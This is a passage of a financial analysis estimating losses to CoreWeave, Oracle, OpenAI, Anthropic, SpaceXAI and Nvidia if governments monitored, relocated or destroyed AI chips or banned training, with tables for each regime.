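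Even seven months is probably optimistic. Suppliers could have demanded payment of their bills, which exceeded CoreWeave's cash. Interest has also risen, from $640 million in the second quarter to $846 million in the third, and the company expects $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in the fourth. CoreWeave normally pays its bills partly by borrowing more, and few lenders would lend to a company whose chips a government had just switched off.

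### A few large customers

Microsoft provided 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's prospectus, and 71 percent in the second quarter of 2025. New contracts have since made the company less dependent on Microsoft. At the start of 2025, one customer accounted for 85 percent of the backlog, and by the end of the year no customer accounted for more than 35 percent. But most of the backlog still came from a few customers. During 2025, OpenAI agreed to pay CoreWeave up to $22.4 billion and Meta up to $14.2 billion, which together equaled more than half of the year-end backlog of $66.8 billion.

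The backlog had grown to $132.5 billion by September 2026. In a crisis it would be worth less than that to CoreWeave, which has to deliver the computing power before it can collect most of the money. CoreWeave had contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts of electrical power but was using just over 1.7. If its existing chips kept earning at the third-quarter rate for five years, they would bring in $73 billion, so at least $59 billion of the backlog depended on equipment that was not yet running.

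The customers' finances matter too. Microsoft and Meta could keep paying for chips they were not allowed to use for training, but OpenAI, which still relies on investors' money to pay for its computing, might not be able to.

### Why Oracle would probably survive

Oracle sold database software for decades before it became a major supplier of rented computing power to AI companies. In the year to May 2025, before most of its AI construction, it reported an operating profit of $17.7 billion on revenue of $57.4 billion. Only about $10 billion of that revenue came from renting out computing power.

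By the end of November 2025, Oracle had a $523 billion backlog of contracts. OpenAI probably accounted for more than half of it, having reportedly agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power over about five years. The comparison below uses Oracle's accounts for that date. Its debt and equity are probably both higher now, because in February 2026 it announced plans to raise another $45 billion to $50 billion during the year, about half of it by selling shares and similar securities.

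| | CoreWeave, June 2026 | Oracle, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Book value of property and equipment | $46.7 billion | about $68 billion |
| Debt | $35.1 billion | about $108 billion |
| Interest for the quarter | $0.6 billion | about $1.1 billion |
| Book equity | $5.0 billion | about $30 billion |
| Share of equipment whose loss would wipe out book equity | 11 percent | about 44 percent |
| Backlog | $104 billion | $523 billion |

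Even the 44 percent understates Oracle's strength. Accounting rules leave most of the value of internally developed software off a company's balance sheet, and Oracle has also reduced its book equity by spending heavily on share buybacks. Its book equity was negative in May 2022, but it kept paying its debts because customers kept paying for its software.

Oracle's cash flow is a better guide. Its operations brought in $20.8 billion after interest in the year to May 2025. If it had lost all $10 billion of that year's revenue from renting out computing power, including the part unrelated to AI, and saved none of the costs, it would still have had more than $10 billion. Interest on its later borrowing might reduce this to about $8 billion a year. CoreWeave has no other business that could pay its lenders while its chips were off.

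Leases are Oracle's weak point. By November 2025 it had promised to pay about $248 billion for leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers, over terms of 15 to 19 years. Once they have all started, they will cost roughly $15 billion a year. If Oracle had to pay for all these buildings and had no chips to put in them, its $8 billion surplus would become a shortfall of about $7 billion a year. The nearly $20 billion of cash and securities it held would cover that for less than three years.

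But Oracle would have time to negotiate, and many of the buildings were unfinished. Its landlords might accept a payment to cancel a lease rather than pursue rent from a company in bankruptcy. Some of the loss would then fall on the developers who borrowed to build the sites, and on their banks. The same shock would probably bankrupt CoreWeave and leave Oracle a smaller, heavily indebted software company, though Oracle's survival would be much less certain if courts enforced every lease.

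### Nebius and IREN

Like many neoclouds, CoreWeave relies on a few big contracts, but some of its rivals have more equity. Nebius signed a contract worth at least $17.4 billion with Microsoft in September 2025 and planned to borrow against it. Nebius had roughly as much equity as debt at the time, so it could have absorbed a much larger loss relative to its size than CoreWeave could.

IREN, which began as a Bitcoin miner, put little of its own money into the GPUs for its $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft. A $3.6 billion loan arranged in early 2026 and $1.9 billion that Microsoft would pay in advance covered about 95 percent of their cost. Unlike CoreWeave, which leases most of its buildings, IREN owns its main sites and their grid connections, which would keep some value if it lost the chips.

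### Who loses after the shareholders

Shareholders absorb losses first, followed by unsecured lenders and then secured lenders, who have a claim on particular chips and contracts. CoreWeave's borrowing costs already reflect this order. Early talks on a new loan tied to customer contracts suggested a yield of 7 to 7.5 percent, about half of what its unsecured junk bonds pay. If a government destroyed half of the equipment CoreWeave had in June, the write-down would be $23.4 billion, of which equity would absorb $5.0 billion and creditors could lose up to $18.4 billion. If it destroyed all the equipment, CoreWeave would have about $12.4 billion of cash and other usable assets left and would owe $54.8 billion to lenders, suppliers and customers who had paid in advance, not counting landlords. If these creditors shared the assets in proportion to their claims, they would get back about 23 cents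 on the dollar, and the lenders would lose about $27 billion. Secured lenders would do better than unsecured ones, but by less than in an ordinary bankruptcy, because the chips securing their loans would be gone.

CoreWeave's customers are also becoming its creditors, because they pay in advance. Their advance payments grew by $2.1 billion in the third quarter, more than the cash the company's operations produced. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits within three months. Customers could have close to $20 billion at stake by the end of 2026, depending on how much of the promised service they have received. If CoreWeave failed, a lab could lose both its computing power and the money it had prepaid for it.

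Nvidia, which owns close to 13 percent of CoreWeave according to Fortune (2026), would share in the shareholders' loss.

### When an owner could gain

A law that removed some chips could enrich the owners of the rest if rents could adjust freely. If the world lost 10 percent of its chips and demand stayed the same, rents would have to rise by more than 11 percent for the remaining owners as a group to collect more than all owners did before. If it lost half, rents would have to more than double. An owner that kept all its chips would gain from any increase.

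Rents in 2026 show how strongly prices can respond to a shortage. On an earnings call, CoreWeave's managers said the company had raised prices by about 25 percent in July and by another 10 percent later in the quarter, and that its older Ampere and Hopper GPUs were priced 30 to 50 percent higher than in the second quarter. Global Data Center Hub warns that such prices will last only until supply catches up, which a ban on new chips would prevent.

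If all of CoreWeave's rents rose by 25 percent, it would take in an extra $3.7 billion a year at almost no extra cost. That is more than its annual interest bill at the third-quarter rate, and nearly three-quarters of its June book equity. Debt magnifies shareholders' gains as much as their losses, because lenders receive the same interest either way.

But long contracts would delay most of this gain. CoreWeave used an average of about 1.6 gigawatts in the third quarter and earned about $0.9 billion a year for each 100 megawatts. Carnegie's model of a new Blackwell site at mid-2026 prices gave $2.4 billion for the same capacity. Part of the gap comes from older chips and from machines that had just come into service, but much of it is probably due to contracts signed when rents were lower. If only a fifth of CoreWeave's capacity could be repriced, a 25 percent rise in rents would bring in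 about $730 million more a year. Customers with long contracts would get most of the benefit, since they would keep scarce chips at the old rent. CoreWeave has not disclosed how much of its revenue comes from short contracts.

A ban on new chips would also leave CoreWeave unable to deliver a large part of its backlog, while the company would still owe rent on the buildings it had leased for that work. But it could cut its capital spending, which it expects to be $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, funded mostly with borrowed money.

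Whether CoreWeave gains depends on demand as well as supply. It probably wouldn't gain under MIRI's draft treaty, which would reduce demand much more than supply. The treaty's fallback, a ban on making new chips, could help CoreWeave if enough uses stayed legal. CoreWeave would gain most from a law that closed many of its competitors' sites, approved CoreWeave's and left its customers free to train models, but none of the three proposals does all of this.

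### The result under each regime

The table shows how much revenue each company would lose. It uses CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and Oracle's revenue of about $4.1 billion from renting out computing power in the quarter to November 2025. Oracle's figures include ordinary cloud services and are probably too low for today, since that business was growing fast. The last row instead shows the write-down in the worst case, where all property and equipment becomes worthless.

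| Regime | CoreWeave's loss | Oracle's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored in place; customers keep paying | close to $0 | close to $0 |
| Monitored in place; all rents fall by 20 percent | $2.9 billion a year | $3.3 billion a year |
| Relocated; idle for six weeks | $1.7 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Relocated; idle for six months | $7.3 billion | $8.2 billion |
| Destroyed | up to $46.7 billion | up to $68 billion |

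Monitoring the chips in place would do CoreWeave little harm if customers had to honor their contracts, because they would bear the cost of the training ban. If the ban released them from those contracts and all rents fell by 20 percent, CoreWeave would lose all the book equity it had in June in about 20 months, in addition to its existing losses. A smaller shock is more likely. If customers who provided a third of its revenue left and CoreWeave replaced them at rents 20 percent lower, it would lose about $1 billion a year. Oracle could cover either loss from its software profits.

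CoreWeave could probably survive a six-week move. A six-month move would use up nearly all its cash and the money its customers owe it, even if suppliers waited for payment. Its lenders might still agree to delay repayment, since the chips would earn them more running in a new building than sold at auction.

Leases on its old buildings could hurt CoreWeave more than having its chips idle during a move. In June it had lease liabilities of $16.5 billion, more than three times its book equity. If it had to pay for its old sites as well as new ones, even a quick move could bankrupt it. This risk applies mainly if a law stricter than MIRI's required working chips to be moved out of large data centers.

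Destroying the chips would bankrupt CoreWeave unless the government compensated it. Replacement chips would not save the company, because it would still owe the loans on the old ones and could hardly borrow to buy more. Oracle would probably keep paying its bondholders from software revenue, provided it could get out of enough of its leases.

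## OpenAI and Anthropic: developers that rent most of their computing

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. If a government destroyed all those chips, the two companies wouldn't have much equipment to write down, but they would lose the computing power they need to serve their customers, and their investors would lose most of the value of their stakes.

### Using chips without owning them

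Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s and Anthropic 1.19 million. Cloud companies owned nearly all of these chips. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic rented mostly from Amazon and Google until it added more suppliers in 2026.

The OpenAI estimate starts from the company's disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity. The model in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. Starting from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives almost the same number. The Anthropic estimate is weaker because it relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, 42 percent as much as OpenAI.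 Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain why its spending was so low relative to its claimed capacity, but Epoch AI's estimate of its chip count still ranges from about 840,000 to 1.7 million.

OpenAI and Anthropic use a minority of the world's AI chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put their combined share of working AI chips at 15 to 20 percent, with OpenAI alone at 10 to 15 percent. The newer estimates give 18 to 24 percent, depending on how many of the chips sold by then were running. Including the labs inside Google, Meta and SpaceX, the total was probably still under half. If these five labs use half their computing for research and training, stopping that work would idle less than a quarter of the world's working chips.

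The two labs' share of the world's computing is probably rising. If they began with 20 percent and quadrupled their computing every year while the world's total tripled, they would use about 80 percent within five years. A later training ban would therefore leave more chips without renters.

### What the labs have promised to pay

Anthropic disclosed its contracts in October 2026 in its Form S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before first selling shares to the public, and updated the figures twice in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the latest total at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. Of that total, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

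OpenAI has not published a comparable filing, so its contracts in the table come from company announcements and press reports.

| Lab and supplier | Amount | Term | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it uses less |
| Anthropic: Google, further TPUs | estimated $125 billion to $150 billion | 2028 to 2031 | outside the filing's table of obligations |
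| Anthropic: Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | no cancellation unless Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Anthropic: Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Anthropic: SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Anthropic: leases on chips | $125.2 billion | five years | excludes interest |
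| OpenAI: Oracle | reportedly $300 billion | about five years | not public |
| OpenAI: Microsoft | $250 billion | not public | signed in October 2025; the companies revised their partnership in April 2026 |
| OpenAI: Amazon | $138 billion | seven to eight years | not public |
| OpenAI: CoreWeave | up to $22.4 billion | about five years | take-or-pay |

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have the firmest claims on Anthropic. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments to them come to roughly $34 billion a year. Anthropic owes this money once they have delivered the computing capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity.

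Other contracts are easier to get out of. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's total is conditional or can be terminated, often because the supplier still needs financing, a building or a permit. For example, $34.9 billion of a deal with the neocloud Lambda will lapse if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility. The $213.8 billion probably excludes the SpaceX contract, because only $4.3 billion of that sum falls due by September 2027 and Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. Anthropic could still be out of both its SpaceX agreements by the end of May 2027.

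Anthropic leases the chips through a program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the buildings and power. Suppliers are also lending it money for this. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists potential financing of $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Broadcom's loans pay the rent on the chips, and the 9 percent interest is added to the debt instead of being due in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, a dollar borrowed at the start becomes a debt of $1.54 after five years.

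Both labs have also announced plans that go well beyond their contracts. OpenAI's four contracts in the table total about $710 billion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in November 2025 of $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years, but a few months later the company was reportedly telling investors to expect it to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. 22V Research (2026) projects, based on Anthropic's deals and announcements, that the company's computing capacity will grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade. If a treaty stopped construction, the labs would owe nothing for capacity they had only planned to order, but they would lose the growth they expected from it.

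### Losing the chips, with and without the bill

A lab that lost access to its chips would lose its revenue immediately, because it needs them to answer every request, and it could not train new models. It might also be spared payments it could not otherwise meet. Which effect is larger depends on whether its contracts still require it to pay for computing it cannot use.

Anthropic's third-quarter accounts allow a rough calculation of both outcomes. Revenue was $16.96 billion, and computing and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion. Sacra, a research firm, reports an operating margin of 15 percent before share-based pay and donations, which implies other costs of about $4.5 billion. Over a year at that pace, Anthropic would take in $67.8 billion, spend $39.5 billion on computing and $18.2 billion on everything else, and have about $10 billion left. (With share-based pay and donations included,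 it made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter.)

If a government destroyed the chips and Anthropic's contracts ended as a result, the company would have no revenue and would still spend $18 billion a year until it cut staff and other costs. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised at least $81 billion. If nearly all of the proceeds went to the company, it now has about $210 billion, enough to cover that spending for more than a decade.

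If Anthropic instead had to pay everything due in the first year, its shortfall would be $89 billion. The bills grow in later years, so its cash would last about two years.

Under most of the contracts, the developers probably wouldn't have to keep paying, because American courts do not usually make a customer pay for a service that a government order has stopped the supplier from providing. The chip leases are riskier for them, since many equipment leases require the renter to keep paying even if the equipment is lost. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes an arrangement in which a separate company bought Google's chips with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of that debt, so it could bear much of the loss if Anthropic stopped paying rent.

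OpenAI would benefit more than Anthropic, relative to its size, from release from its computing contracts. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and its Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year. It can pay such bills only by growing very fast or raising more money from investors, and the destruction of its chips would prevent both. Its suppliers would probably have to settle for a fraction of what it owed. Anthropic's suppliers would have more reason to sue, because Anthropic has the cash to pay them.

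### Why most of the loss would be lost growth

Anthropic began trading on November 19, 2026. Its shares closed at $97.17, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, gives a closing value of $1.27 trillion, but also says that the value briefly passed $2 trillion that day. The higher closing value is almost certainly correct, because it implies that the company reached $2 trillion at about $111 a share, and the shares opened at $111.50. If the company had closed at $1.27 trillion, the price would have had to rise above $150 to reach $2 trillion. Fortune reported that by December 4 the shares were about 45 percent above their offer price of $83, which would make the company worth about $2.2 trillion.

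The first-day value was 26 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, or 22 times the $80 billion annual pace that Sacra estimates for the end of October. Physical assets account for very little of that value. The company's largest asset is probably its cash, most of which came from investors. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion.

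A company that earns a steady $10 billion a year might be worth $250 billion if investors paid a generous 25 times its profit. Adding $210 billion in cash gives $460 billion. The remaining $1.3 trillion, about three-quarters of the first-day value, depends on Anthropic becoming much larger or more profitable.

Investors already expected very fast growth before the listing, when Anthropic was valued at $965 billion. PitchBook (2026) calculated that this valuation assumed 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion, five to seven times the company's third-quarter pace. It also assumed that Anthropic would keep 40 to 50 percent of that revenue after the direct costs of serving customers. A law that held Anthropic at its present size could therefore destroy more than $1 trillion of market value even if no machines were damaged.

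### Would a slowdown give the labs cheap computing?

Some people who follow the industry expect a slowdown to hurt clouds more than labs. They argue that a lab can cut its research and training quickly, while a cloud has already paid for chips and buildings that it must use for years to recover the cost. Idle chips would bring rents down, so the labs could serve their existing customers more cheaply while they wait for investors to return.

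This argument is strongest for a ban on training that lets labs keep running their existing models. OpenAI used about half its computing in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and training. Anthropic probably devotes an even larger share to research. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers accounted for $2.4 billion of the company's $8.9 billion bill for computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

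If Anthropic could stop paying for half its computing and keep all its customers, its yearly surplus would rise from $10 billion to $30 billion. If it could stop paying for three-quarters, the surplus would be about $40 billion.

But a training ban probably wouldn't release Anthropic from its contracts, because the cloud providers could still deliver every chip they had promised, and Anthropic could still use them to run Claude, its AI model. If it had to pay the full $70.7 billion due in the first year while its revenue stayed at the third-quarter pace, it would be $21 billion short.

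This would be manageable. Anthropic would need revenue of about $89 billion to break even, only 11 percent more than its estimated pace in October. Its payments average $106 billion a year through 2030, so over the whole period it would need about $125 billion a year, less than double its third-quarter pace. Leaving the SpaceX contract would lower that figure. Sales of existing models could plausibly grow this much, since many businesses are still learning to use them and the idle training chips could serve new customers. A ban would also stop rivals from releasing better models, so a model that would normally be out of date within months could keep bringing in revenue for years.

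The danger is a price war, because every lab would have spare chips it had to pay for anyway and would gain from any customer who paid more than the small extra cost of serving them. Businesses could also run free Chinese models on cheap rented chips. Most of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice, and in June it had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's fair value would fall by 70 to 81 percent if it kept less than 35 percent of its revenue after direct costs.

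Lower rents would do little to help the labs through such a price war, because they have already committed to spending fixed sums. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon run until 2036. Anthropic could benefit mainly by replacing the capacity it rents from SpaceX, which will cost about $37 billion a year at full delivery. If rents fell by 20 percent, replacing it would save about $7 billion a year. The saving might be larger, because Anthropic already pays significantly more for short-term computing than under its long contracts. A small developer with no fixed commitments would get the full benefit of cheaper chips.

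Even in the best case, shareholders would lose heavily. At the same multiple of 25 times profit, a surplus of $30 billion a year would be worth $750 billion. Including its cash, Anthropic would be worth about $960 billion, roughly $800 billion less than on its first trading day. The ban would raise its current income but eliminate the much larger future profits that investors had already paid for.

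OpenAI would have a harder time. Halving its 2025 cloud bill would have saved about $8 billion and still left its costs some $13 billion above its revenue. It would have needed new money from investors just after the law removed their main reason to invest. Its revenue has probably grown a good deal since then, but so has its computing bill, which it expected to reach about $50 billion in 2026.

Destroying the chips would leave no cheap computing to rent. If some chips survived and rents rose, long contracts would protect the labs, but SpaceX could end its contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice and rent the computing to a customer willing to pay more. Anthropic also warns in its filing that Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which compete with it, could put their own computing needs first.

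### SpaceXAI: a lab that owns its chips

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the AI lab inside Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. At the end of 2025 it used the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s, about 550,000 of them in its own two Colossus data centers in Memphis. SpaceX has already bought the chips, so a training ban could not cancel the lab's largest cost the way it might cancel the rent of a developer that leases its chips.

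In 2026 SpaceX began renting much of this capacity to Anthropic, so a ban on training would affect SpaceX mainly through its rental income. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX told regulators in June it could "easily" find other customers if Anthropic left, because frontier computing was so scarce. A training ban would end that scarcity. One customer, reportedly Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion in the third quarter, or 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue. At the full rate, Anthropic will pay about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly half of SpaceX's revenue if its other sales stay the same.

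Anthropic could save up to $37 billion a year by ending its rental from SpaceX, and SpaceX would lose the same amount, minus whatever a new tenant paid. If the chips were destroyed, SpaceX would lose both the rent and the machines but keep its rockets and its satellite internet business.

### Employees paid in shares

Anthropic's employees have much of their wealth in the company. Cameron counts about 1.8 billion stock options, which let them buy shares at an average of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. These were worth over $270 billion at the first day's close, about 15 percent of the company's value. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined holdings of the roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion at the lower offer price, an average of $44 million each. Holdings are very unequal, with around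 600 people having more than $100 million each. If the share price fell by 90 percent, the average option would still be worth nearly $7, so many employees would remain rich after a crash that cost recent buyers most of their investment. IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell a limited part of their holdings from the first day, which would pass the risk on those shares to the buyers. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, so charities would bear much of the founders' loss. All of these losses are already included in the fall in Anthropic's market value.

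### Anthropic's result under each regime

The table shows Anthropic's surplus or shortfall over one year, with sales at their third-quarter pace whenever its chips are running. Anthropic pays only for the computing it uses in the first column and the full $70.7 billion due in the second. The training ban removes half of its need for computing, and the relocation rows assume all its chips stop at once.

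| Regime | Pays only for what it uses | Pays everything due |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention, but no growth | surplus of $10 billion | shortfall of $21 billion |
| Monitored in place; training banned | surplus of $30 billion | shortfall of $21 billion |
| Relocated; idle for six weeks | surplus of $7 billion | shortfall of $29 billion |
| Relocated; idle for six months | shortfall of $4 billion | shortfall of $55 billion |
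| Destroyed | shortfall of $18 billion | shortfall of $89 billion |

The first two rows have the same shortfall in the second column because Anthropic ordered its future computing on the assumption that it would grow. In that column, a training ban hurts Anthropic only by making that growth less likely.

A well-organized move could cost much less than the table's figures. If about half of Anthropic's chips do research, the authorities could move those first and leave the rest serving customers. Once the first group was running again, it could serve customers while the second group moved. Anthropic would lose research time but little revenue. If all the chips stopped for six months instead, many customers would probably switch to any rival whose chips were still running, and some would not come back.

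Anthropic has enough cash to cover any of these first-year shortfalls. The lost growth matters far more to its shareholders. If the chips were destroyed with no prospect of replacement, shareholders would be left with at most the $210 billion of cash, which is 12 percent of the first-day value, and suppliers would claim part of that.

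## Nvidia and its suppliers: orders not yet delivered

Customers have already paid Nvidia for most of the chips they use, so Nvidia would lose almost nothing directly if a government destroyed them. Some recent deliveries are still unpaid. Payment is usually due soon after a chip arrives, but Nvidia gives some creditworthy customers between 90 days and a year to pay, according to its report to regulators for the quarter to July 2026. Customers owed Nvidia $33.4 billion in October 2025, according to company commentary that Boardroom Alpha republished, and the balance grew by $24.6 billion in the six months to July 2026. Customers would normally still owe this money after losing the chips.

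Nvidia's larger exposure is to chips it has not yet delivered. If orders stopped, it would lose the profit on future sales and be left with unsold stock and contracts to buy more components.

### What Nvidia sells, and to whom

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, about twice its revenue a year earlier. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion, or 93 percent. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products, was 74.8 percent.

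Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data center products, or 56 percent, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Other AI clouds, industry and ordinary businesses bought $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. This faster-growing group includes the neoclouds, which buy chips with borrowed money and would be the first to stop ordering in a crisis.

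In July, five direct customers accounted for 70 percent of the money owed to Nvidia. Some direct customers are manufacturers that build the chips into servers for other companies, so this figure doesn't show how few companies end up using the chips.

Nvidia's future orders are harder to measure than Oracle's or CoreWeave's. In November 2025 its executives cited "visibility" into $500 billion of spending on its most advanced chips over the next 14 months, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). That now looks roughly right, since Nvidia's revenue for the fiscal year ending in January 2027 will be about $424 billion if it meets its forecast of $130 billion for the current quarter.

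Nvidia's visibility into future sales does not bind customers as firmly as a contract would. In July, Nvidia had only $3.2 billion of revenue still to come from contracts longer than a year. Accounting rules let companies leave shorter contracts out of this figure, so it excludes ordinary purchase orders. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much customers would have to pay if they cancelled. Customers had paid $2.8 billion in advance, less than three days of Nvidia's sales.

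### Promises to suppliers

Nvidia orders processors from TSMC and memory from a few other companies, often years ahead. Its supply commitments rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $119 billion by April 2026, $279 billion by July and $390 billion by October.

These commitments grew much faster than sales. In the October quarter of 2025, they covered about nine months of production costs at that quarter's pace. A year later, they covered about three and a quarter years at the new pace. If Nvidia grows as planned, the 2026 commitments would last less than two years. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that management expects growth of roughly 75 percent in the next fiscal year and has supply agreements through the end of the decade.

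Most of the July commitments were due within three fiscal years: $92 billion by January 2027, $87 billion in the following fiscal year and $88 billion in the year after that. They were mainly for memory and manufacturing capacity. The Tom's Hardware headline *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* gives a figure for memory alone, but total supply commitments rose by the same amount that quarter, so memory's share is uncertain.

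Nvidia can cancel, postpone or change some of these agreements before it places a firm order, sometimes at a cost. It does not disclose how many.

### The charge if orders stopped

Suppose every data center order stopped permanently and the unsold goods became worthless. Nvidia had $31.6 billion of inventory in July, and the table uses that figure as its estimate for October. Book equity was probably about $266 billion by then: the $229.0 billion reported in July, plus $65.3 billion of profit, minus $28.1 billion returned to shareholders.

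| Share of supply commitments Nvidia must pay | Immediate charge before tax | Charge as a share of book equity |
|---|---|---|
| None | $32 billion | 12 percent |
| 25 percent | $129 billion | 49 percent |
| 50 percent | $227 billion | 85 percent |
| 100 percent | $422 billion | 159 percent |

If Nvidia had to pay for about 60 percent of its commitments, the charge would wipe out its book equity. A smaller percentage would probably be enough, because about $96 billion of Nvidia's assets in July were shares in other companies, including AI companies whose value would fall in the same crisis.

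Nvidia could run short of cash sooner. In July, it had $56.6 billion in cash and bonds, less than the $92 billion it had promised to pay suppliers by January. It could collect what customers owed and stop buying back its own shares, which cost $39 billion in the first half of the fiscal year. But its remaining businesses could not support the company at its present size. Their sales were $8.2 billion in the October quarter, less than the company's operating expenses of $9.2 billion, which do not include the cost of making its products.

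Nvidia's lost profit is a separate and probably larger loss. Data center products earn a gross profit of about $80 billion a quarter, or $322 billion a year, at a gross margin of 74.8 percent. If Nvidia cut its operating expenses in proportion to its lost sales, it would lose about $288 billion a year before tax. Investors expected much higher profits. Growth of 75 percent would bring next year's revenue to about $740 billion and gross profit to roughly $530 billion, at the 71 to 72 percent margin Nvidia forecasts for the current quarter.

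Some of the charge would be a transfer from Nvidia to its suppliers. If Nvidia paid $195 billion for components it no longer wanted, the suppliers would receive that money and save the cost of making any components they had not yet started.

### Guarantees for customers' buildings

Nvidia has also promised to help customers pay for data centers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia could owe up to $118 billion under its guarantees, of which up to $105 billion relates to construction for OpenAI.

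The OpenAI guarantees cover a site in Pike County, Ohio, with room for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. If OpenAI's affiliate defaults on its leases, Nvidia must cover defined parts of the rent and power bills. In return, the site will use Nvidia equipment almost exclusively. Each guarantee generally takes effect only when its lease begins. Nvidia expects the first of nine construction phases to finish in its 2029 fiscal year, which starts in early 2028. A ban that stopped construction before then would probably cost Nvidia little under these guarantees, but the same ban in the early 2030s could cost it tens of billions of dollars.

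Nvidia is more exposed today through its $36 billion of agreements with AI clouds. The clouds buy Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia promises to rent any computing power they don't sell to other customers. A training ban that left chips idle could force Nvidia to pay. If a government destroyed the chips, Nvidia would probably owe nothing, because the clouds would have no computing power to rent out.

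*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. That total is a poor estimate of what Nvidia would lose in a shutdown, because it combines firm orders with promises that might never take effect.

### The H20: a small real test

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers after earlier US rules barred sales of its faster chips there, so few buyers elsewhere wanted it.

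Nvidia warned on April 15 of charges of up to $5.5 billion. The charge it recorded for the quarter to April 27 was smaller, about $4.5 billion, because it could reuse some materials. That figure is consistent with Nvidia's gross margin, which was 60.5 percent for the quarter and would have been about 71 percent without the charge, much closer to its usual level.

Nvidia's later filings can also be used to estimate how much of the H20 charge was for inventory and how much was for goods that Nvidia had promised to buy. Subtracting the second-quarter figures from the first-half figures for that fiscal year leaves about $2.3 billion of inventory provisions and $3.0 billion of charges for excess purchase obligations in the first quarter, when Nvidia took the H20 charge. These figures cover all products, but if the H20 charge split in the same proportion, about $2.0 billion of it was for inventory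 and $2.5 billion for purchase obligations.

Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the rule took effect. It could not ship another $2.5 billion, and it estimated it would lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. If the goods it wrote off were meant for those $10.5 billion of sales, Nvidia lost the $4.5 billion it wrote off and another $6 billion in profit that never appeared in its accounts.

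Nvidia recovered little of this. In the following quarter, it sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million (4 percent) of the charge. The US government then agreed to license sales to China, but H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter covered by the November 2025 earnings call, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. Political tensions and stronger Chinese competitors prevented large orders. Nvidia's current forecast still assumes no sales of data center computing products in China. Customers may not return after a ban ends if they have found another supplier.

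AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs, did better. The same policy led it to take a charge of about $800 million on its MI308 chip. It later obtained licenses, sold some of the chips in China and reversed about $360 million of the charge at the end of 2025.

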